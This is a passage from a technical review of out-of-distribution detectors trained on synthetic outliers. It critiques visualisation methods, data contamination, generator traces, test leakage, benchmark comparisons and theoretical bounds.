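This adjustment removes information about spread. For example, suppose three known requests lie in a row, one unit apart, and three outliers lie in another row, ten units apart and far from the first. With widths of 1 for the requests and 10 for the outliers, the neighbor probabilities for a point at the end of either row are 82% for the nearer of the other two points in that row and 18% for the farther one. The two groups can therefore look equally compact in the plot, although the outliers are ten times as spread out. A two-dimensional plot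 of many well-separated intents also has to distort some of the gaps between them, because at most three points can be equally far apart in a plane, while 512 dimensions have room for 513.

Before interpreting a t-SNE plot, one has to know which points and which features it contains, and the published plots differ in both:

- Zheng and colleagues plot real test requests, using the features of each trained detector. Without outliers in training, the unknown requests scatter around the known ones, and with POG's outliers they separate more clearly. This concerns what the detector learned, and it agrees with the rise in AUROC. It doesn't show where the generated sentences lie.
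- Marek and colleagues plot known, unknown and generated requests together, using features from BERT. The generated ones form clusters close to the known ones without mixing with them. But BERT isn't the detector, and the clusters might separate because of broken grammar.
- Du and colleagues plot the features of real hens and the outlier vectors sampled around them. The vectors come from before the decoding step, so the plot would look the same if Stable Diffusion drew a perfectly normal hen from each one.

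A researcher can check a plot by counting how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the full space are still among its ten nearest in the plot, and by redrawing it with other settings. To show that two groups are separate, it is better to measure the separation in the full space and use the plot only as an illustration.

### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

A gradient map shows how strongly each pixel affects a classifier's output. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy produced sharp maps for both known and unknown images, while those trained with the confidence loss produced sharp maps only for known images. When house numbers were the known data, these classifiers' maps of unknown images were almost blank, which is consistent with their nearly perfect detection. The maps matched detection performance less closely when CIFAR-10 was the known data.

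Lee and colleagues take the blank maps to mean that a good detector gives more pixels a similar importance. A more mundane explanation is that the confidence loss trains the detector to make flat predictions on outliers, and if a prediction stays flat when the image changes slightly, no pixel can affect it much. In that case, the maps confirm that the low confidence carried over to these images but don't show which features caused it.

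A very confident classifier can also produce a blank or faint map if the program differentiates the winning probability $p$. With two classes, the slope of $p$ with respect to the difference between the logits is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only 0.001 at 99.9%. Differentiating the logit instead avoids this problem.

The maps are also "guided", meaning the backward pass discards negative signals at each ReLU unit. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units with weights of 1, and the signals coming back through them are 3 and −5. The true gradient is −2, so brightening the pixel lowers the output. The guided value is 3, because the −5 is discarded. Guided maps tend to look cleaner, but they don't give the actual effect of each pixel.

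Grad-CAM works with larger regions. It takes the last convolutional layer, whose channels $A^k$ are coarse grids over the image, and weights each channel by the average gradient $\alpha_k$ of a chosen score:

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

If a map weights two channels by 2 and −1, a cell with activations 3 and 1 gets 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 and is highlighted. A cell with activations 1 and 4 gets 2·1 − 1·4 = −2, which is set to zero. A map for the "barn" logit explains why the classifier predicts "barn". Explaining a rejection requires a map for the detector's own score, such as the energy. The sign of that score determines whether the map highlights what looks unfamiliar or what looks familiar.

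Yoon and colleagues use Grad-CAM to compare a detector trained on Dream-OOD's images with one trained on SONA's. They argue that the Dream-OOD detector handles far inputs but misses the details that matter for near ones, such as a deer's antlers, while SONA's detector picks them up. The AUROC results on near inputs support the general claim. The Grad-CAM maps illustrate it but are too coarse to prove the part about antlers. For a standard 224 × 224 input, the last grid of their ResNet-18 network has 7 × 7 cells spaced 32 pixels apart, so a deer's antlers and head can easily share a cell.

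A common test of a saliency map is to cover the region it highlights and see whether the detector's score changes more than when a random region of the same size is covered. Another is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. The covering test is less reliable for out-of-distribution detectors, because a grey rectangle used as the cover is itself out-of-distribution, and the detector may react to it regardless of what is underneath.

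SONA's outliers allow a better version, since each has a source photograph with nearly the same background. One can paste parts of the source back into the outlier and measure the energy, where a lower value means more familiar. The results for the barn might look like this:

| Image | Energy |
|---|---|
| Source photograph of the barn | −12.0 |
| Outlier with the airliner | −5.0 |
| Outlier with the barn pasted back | −11.0 |
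| Outlier with the original background pasted back | −5.5 |

With these invented numbers, the object accounts for almost all of the change, as SONA is designed to ensure. If pasting the background back had restored the energy instead, the detector would be relying on traces the diffusion model left in the background. The pasted edges need their own control, such as a patch moved between two ordinary barn photographs. SONA's saved masks can't be used directly as the outline because they change at every denoising step.

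### Explanations in terms of concepts

A map shows where in an image a detector reacts, but not which property it reacts to. A highlighted patch of sky may matter for its colour, its smoothness or the absence of a roof. Concept-based explanations are meant to identify the property by describing a feature vector as a combination of directions that people can name, such as "feathers", "water" or "brick wall". If "water" strongly raises a bird detector's confidence even when there is no bird in the picture, the detector has learned the wrong thing. Comparing each concept's effect on confidence before and after training on outliers would show what the outliers changed.

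Such an explanation is only as good as its list of concepts. One can test the list by rebuilding each feature vector from its concept values alone, passing it to the last layer and checking whether the detector still works. If AUROC is 90% with the original features and 88% with the rebuilt ones, the concepts keep 38 of the 40 points above chance. If it drops to 60%, they keep only 10, and most of what the detector relies on is missing from the explanation.

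The test has to use the detection score, because concepts that perfectly explain how a model classifies inputs may not explain why a detector rejects some of them. For example, concepts that preserve only the differences between logits would reproduce every classification but lose the logits' overall level, which an energy detector depends on.

The names given to concept directions also need testing. A direction that someone labelled "water" after seeing a few pictures may respond to anything blue. Researchers could catch some of these mistakes by showing new pictures with high and low values to people who haven't seen the label, and asking what the pictures in each group have in common. They could catch others by editing the water out of a photograph and checking that the concept value falls.

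## When a detector trained on synthetic outliers can be trusted

A detector trained on synthetic outliers can fail because some of the outliers were actually in-distribution, or because it learned to recognise the generator's output instead of unfamiliar content. It can also look better than it is if its developers tuned it on the test data. A good AUROC does not rule out any of these problems.

### Known requests labelled as outliers

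Zheng and colleagues tested heavy contamination by training one version of their intent classifier with raw, unlabelled user requests as the outliers, although many of these were requests the assistant supports. On the Bixby intents, AUROC fell from 72.7% without outliers to 33.7%. Guessing gives 50%, so this detector usually ranked a known request as more of an outlier than an unknown one.

Zheng and colleagues describe a drop on all metrics, but their tables show such a collapse only on the Bixby intents. AUROC rose from 92.9% to 93.5% on OSQ and from 88.4% to 92.8% on Bixby's chitchat. The OSQ result is surprising because about 98% of the requests in that mixture were known ones.

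A small calculation suggests how both results are possible. Take the supported request "turn on the flashlight", and let $r$ be its frequency among the outliers divided by its frequency among the labelled requests. The labelled copies push the probability $p$ of the correct class up, and the mislabelled copies push the prediction towards a flat one. With $K$ classes and the entropy regularisation that Zheng and colleagues use, the two balance where

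$$\log\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{r\,p}.$$

The table gives the solution for Bixby's 67 domains, along with the ideal prediction under the confidence loss.

| Frequency among outliers relative to labelled data, $r$ | Entropy regularisation | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 67% |
| 1 | 30% | 51% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 10% |

If the outliers contain all the known requests in their usual proportions, $r$ is about 1 for each of them, and they all drop to around 30%. An unknown request has no labelled copies at all, so its ideal prediction is flat, at 1.5% per class. Known requests still rank above unknown ones and AUROC survives, which may be what happened on OSQ. (A threshold chosen before the contamination would now reject nearly everything.)

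Contamination does more harm when it is uneven. Suppose the flashlight request makes up 1% of the labelled data but 10% of the user logs. Confidence on that request falls to 6.5%, while confidence on a known request that is rare in the logs stays near 100%. Confidence on an unknown request that resembles the rare one may also stay that high. The Bixby outliers came from real logs, where a few popular commands probably dominate. This could explain an AUROC below 50%, though that is only a guess.

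Classification accuracy is a poor way to detect this fault, because the correct domain still ranks first with a probability of 6.5% when the other 66 get 1.4% each. Accuracy on known requests fell only from 91.2% to 90.4% on the Bixby data and from 92.6% to 89.8% on OSQ.

The overall acceptance rate can hide the fault too. An assistant with 150 equally common intents could reject every request for seven of them and still accept 95% of known requests. A developer therefore needs the acceptance rate for each intent, measured on held-out known requests at the threshold the product will use.

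### Traces of the generator

Known images are usually photographs, while synthetic outlier images come from a network such as Stable Diffusion. A classifier could lower its training loss by recognising faint marks that the generator's decoder leaves in the outliers, without learning anything about unfamiliar objects.

Research on a different task, detecting AI-generated images, shows that detectors can rely on such marks. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, studied inpainting, in which a diffusion model replaces part of a photograph. The model passes the whole picture through its autoencoder, which slightly alters even the unedited parts. Most of the detectors they tested relied on this alteration. When the researchers removed it and left the generated object in place, the accuracy of two commercial services fell from over 90% to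 about 55%. In a separate test, a detector usually flagged genuine photographs as fake after they had merely passed through the autoencoder.

The analogy breaks down because the standard test outliers for OOD detection are ordinary photographs with no decoder marks. A detector that relied on those marks alone would do no better on them, so the published gains of Dream-OOD and NCIS must come from something else. Decoder marks could still make synthetic outliers less useful for training by giving the classifier an easy way to tell them from real training images. A detector trained on such outliers could also reject a photograph of a known object because someone had retouched it with an AI tool.

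Marks left by resizing are a bigger concern for the published figures, because test images can carry them too. Doorenbos and colleagues found that resizing had a large effect on NCIS, and noticed that the big drops in performance seemed to occur when training outliers and test images had been resized by different methods.

One set of results in their comparison fits this. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Dream-OOD wrongly accepts 1.1% of the images in iSUN but 70.9% of those in Places365. This gap might come from how researchers prepared the images, since both collections show scenes and their content can hardly explain it.

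A direct control would be to use generated images both as outliers and as examples of the known classes, so that being generated would no longer imply being an outlier. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2023), in *SIO*, tried only the second part. They used a GAN to generate a million images of the known CIFAR classes, labelled them with those classes, and made them a fifth of the known-class images in every training batch. Averaged over 18 detection methods on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 86.3% to 89.0% on near outliers and from 92.1% to 94.1% on far ones. Accuracy on the known classes rose from 95.1% to 95.6%.

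None of the 18 methods trains on generated outlier images, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a detector relies on generator traces. It does show that the control is practical as long as generated images are a minority of the training set. When all the images were pooled, about 95% of the training set was synthetic and detection got worse.

The one exception on CIFAR-10 was outlier exposure, which trains on real outliers. Its AUROC on far inputs fell slightly, from 97.2% to 96.9%. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that far detection on CIFAR-10 depends mostly on low-level image statistics, and that adding generated images of known classes blurs the difference in those statistics between known and far inputs. If they are right, part of the high score came from low-level statistics rather than from recognising unfamiliar objects.

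A developer can also run a check without retraining, by passing known test photographs through the generator's autoencoder and measuring how many the detector then rejects. If the rejection rate rises from 5% to 40% while the pictures look the same, the detector is responding to traces the decoder leaves in the images.

### What a fair test withholds

Lee and colleagues used images from each set of test outliers to tune the weight of the outlier loss, the batch size and the learning rate. The values they listed give 21 × 2 × 3 = 126 possible combinations, and they reported the best test result for each method.

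Suppose all the combinations of settings were equally good and their results differed only by chance. The best of 126 independent results would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. A classifier trained without outliers has only six combinations to try, because it has no outlier weight to choose, and its best result would on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. The outlier method would therefore appear better by about 1.3 standard deviations even if the outliers had no effect.

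This kind of luck can't plausibly explain the rise in detected scenes from 14.0% to 39.1%. The separate tuning for each test set is a bigger problem, because each row of the results may come from a different detector, and a product can use only one. Hendrycks and colleagues objected to tuning on the test outliers.

Information about the test data can also leak in less obvious ways. Zheng and colleagues trained without labelled unknown requests, but their validation sets contained 100 of them for OSQ and 1,200 for Bixby, from the same sources as the test requests. Their classifier's vocabulary also covered every word in the known and unknown data, whereas in real use an unanticipated word would have no entry of its own. All the classifiers they compared share this setup, so it may not favour POG, but it could inflate every figure.

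In a fair test, the developers fix every choice before they see the test outliers or know their subjects. These choices include the prompts, the number of synthetic outliers, the resizing method, the loss weight, the stopping point and the detection score. Any validation outliers come from a different source. They then use the same detector on all the test sets, with a single threshold chosen from known data. The baseline gets as many tuning runs as the new method.

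Evaluators also have to check that the test outliers belong to no known category and are unrelated to the training outliers. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes checking the test photographs by hand for known categories. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues dropped Tiny ImageNet from their near-OOD tests because it had served as training data for outlier exposure.

### Comparisons on common benchmarks

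Tao and colleagues report that NPOS lowers FPR95 by 13.4 points compared with VOS. In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared both with methods invented by others. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the variation over repeated runs where available. RotPred uses no outliers and trains the network to recognise how far an image is rotated.

| Training | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
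|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 88.0 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| RotPred, no outliers | 92.7 ± 0.3 | 76.4 ± 0.2 | 81.6 ± 0.2 | 92.6 ± 0.1 |
| VOS | 87.7 ± 0.5 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 82.5 ± 0.1 | 91.0 ± 0.3 |
| NPOS | 89.8 ± 0.3 | 78.4 ± 0.4 | 79.4 ± 0.4 | 94.5 ± 0.1 |
| Real outliers | 94.8 | 88.3 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

On near outliers, VOS scores within a point of the plain softmax baseline. NPOS does better than VOS on CIFAR-10 but worse on the other two datasets, where it also falls below the baseline. On far outliers, NPOS does best by a wide margin, and training on real outliers does worst. The advantage that Tao and colleagues found for NPOS therefore reappears on far outliers, the kind they tested, but not consistently on near ones.

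A second comparison weakens the case for using real outliers to detect near inputs. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues modified the *OpenOOD* setup, trained every model for twice as long, and averaged three runs. They used only the other CIFAR dataset as near outliers. LogitNorm, another method without outliers, rescales each logit vector to a fixed length during training. The figures are AUROC on near and far outliers and accuracy on known images, all in percent.

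| Training | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 86.7 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| No outliers, energy score | 86.2 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 78.1 |
| LogitNorm, no outliers | 91.5 | 96.9 | 94.5 | 75.0 | 82.6 | 76.2 |
| VOS | 87.4 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 78.4 |
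| Real outliers | 88.6 | 97.2 | 95.2 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 77.8 |

In this benchmark, real outliers improve near-OOD detection over the softmax score by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.8 in the other benchmark. On CIFAR-100 they reduce it by 1.6 points, compared with a gain of 8.0 in the other. The training schedules differ, but the most likely reason is that real outliers help most when they resemble the test outliers, and the resemblance is weaker without Tiny ImageNet in the test.

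The energy score is the best baseline for VOS, which is trained to separate energies. VOS improves on it by 1.2 points on near inputs for CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing elsewhere, without reducing accuracy.

Li and Zhang report the variation between runs, which is sometimes very large. The next table gives FPR95 (ID positive) on far outliers and accuracy on known images, in percent. CIDER, which uses no outliers, trains the network to pull images of the same class together and push different classes apart.

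| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, accuracy | ImageNet, FPR95 | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 16.3 ± 0.7 | 94.0 | 49.6 ± 1.8 | 75.1 | 46.3 | 73.1 |
| VOS | 42.4 ± 21.1 | 95.1 | 58.6 ± 1.5 | 74.7 | 46.0 | 76.3 |
| NPOS | 14.4 ± 0.9 | 94.0 | 51.4 ± 1.9 | 74.5 | 50.4 | 69.9 |
| HamOS | 10.5 ± 0.8 | 94.7 | 46.7 ± 1.4 | 76.1 | 44.6 | 76.1 |

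VOS's results on CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of 21 points across training runs, so a developer who trained it once might find it excellent or useless. NPOS is 6.4 points less accurate than VOS at classifying the known ImageNet images. It also detects outliers less well than CIDER on two of the three datasets, so its synthetic outliers bring no clear benefit there.

HamOS adds outliers to CIDER's loss, so the gap between their rows is a fair estimate of what the outliers contribute. The gap is 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. HamOS also trains an ordinary classification output, which may explain some of its accuracy. Li and Zhang report a 27% improvement over NPOS on CIFAR-10, which amounts to 3.9 points. They invented HamOS, so its row deserves more caution than the other three.

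Neither of these last two comparisons includes outliers generated by diffusion models in its main results. Such outliers appear to reduce accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet-100, Doorenbos and colleagues list an accuracy of 87.6% without outliers, 87.5% with Dream-OOD and 87.2% with NCIS. They ran NCIS with three seeds but copied the other figures from the Dream-OOD paper, and they don't show how much those figures vary between runs.

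In tests of NCIS with stronger networks, replacing the ResNet-34 with a ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-100 from 34.9% to 22.2%. This 12.7-point drop is larger than NCIS's 4.9-point advantage over Dream-OOD. Because only the network changed, the comparison can't show whether a strong network still gains much from synthetic outliers.

### What theory can promise

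If known and unknown inputs overlap, even the best possible detector makes mistakes. When both kinds are equally common, its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}^* = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{ID}}, P_{\text{OOD}}),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. Nebioglu and colleagues apply this formula to real and generated images, but it holds for any two distributions. A similar argument limits AUROC to at most $1 - (1-\mathrm{TV})^2/2$.

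For example, suppose 20% of known pictures and 40% of unknown ones are too blurred to tell apart, and the rest are unmistakable. The distance is then 0.8. No detector can exceed an accuracy of 90% or an AUROC of 98% on this data, however good its training outliers are.

A good detector may exist and still be impossible to learn, because training does not include the real unknown inputs. A detector that accepts some unknown inputs will miss every unknown input in deployment if they all come from that accepted set. No training method can therefore ensure that a detector catches every possible kind of unknown input, and any guarantee has to assume something about how the training outliers relate to the real ones.

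One simple assumption is enough. Suppose that no input is more than $C$ times as common among the real outliers as among the synthetic ones. Then

$$\text{miss rate on real outliers} \;\le\; C \times \text{miss rate on synthetic outliers}.$$

If the detector misses 1% of fresh synthetic outliers and $C$ is 5, it misses at most 5% of the real ones. But if the real outliers include any that the generator never produces, as can happen when it covers the boundary incompletely, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

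Generator traces also make the bound vacuous. If every synthetic image carries traces of the decoder and no real image does, the two distributions don't overlap, even if the objects in the pictures match perfectly. Sampled feature vectors that no input can produce don't overlap with real ones either. A guarantee would then require assuming that the detector is unaffected by the traces, or that its boundary extends sensibly from impossible vectors to possible ones.

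Zheng and colleagues compare their task with positive-unlabelled learning, in which a classifier learns from examples of one class and unlabelled data. Researchers in that field make the coverage assumption, which is that the unlabelled data cover everything outside the class. Zheng and colleagues don't make this assumption for user requests, because the space of unknown requests is usually too large. The assumption is also hard to check before deployment, because that would require a sample of the real unknown inputs.

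### Do realistic outliers train better detectors?

Lee and colleagues observed early on that photographs were more useful training outliers than artificial noise when the known data were house numbers. They took this as support for using outliers close to the known data. But photographs differ from noise in realism and variety as well as in distance from the known data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

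The clearest evidence is for the effect of distance between the synthetic outliers and the known classes. NCIS has a setting that controls this distance while the rest of the method stays the same. As Doorenbos and colleagues moved the outliers closer, detection on CIFAR-100 improved until the images became too similar to the training data, and then it got worse. In the same study, detection kept improving as the number of outliers grew, roughly following a power law. More outliers usually mean more variety, so this test doesn't show whether the number or the variety improved detection.

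Image quality matters when synthetic images represent the known classes rather than outliers. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues repeated their experiment with images of the known classes generated by six class-conditional GANs. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower for better images. Average AUROC rose with each improvement in FID, from 89.3% for the worst GAN (FID 4.40) to 91.7% for the best (FID 2.67). This result does not carry over to synthetic outliers, because they have no class they are supposed to look like.

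Several results suggest that outliers don't need to be realistic. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* reports that VOS, which generates feature vectors rather than images, has a lower FPR95 than training with GAN-made images, by 12.8 points on a set of driving scenes and 13.4 on PASCAL VOC. The VOS developers ran this comparison themselves. In dialogue, none of the five example sentences printed for the POG variant with the highest AUROC is grammatical.

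Doorenbos and colleagues argue for legibility, saying that their outliers stay closer to the meaning of the class than Dream-OOD's and so give the classifier a better signal. Their new embedding did reduce errors, but it may have done so by moving the outliers closer to the known data, not by making them more legible. The change in resizing had a larger effect, though it doesn't alter the subject of the picture.

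Readable outliers are still useful because someone can remove the mislabelled ones. In the distance results, outliers help more as they approach the known classes, but slightly closer than the best distance, some are inputs from the known classes mislabelled as outliers. Inspection therefore matters most near that distance, but people also find outliers hardest to judge there, as with a hen that has a distorted comb.
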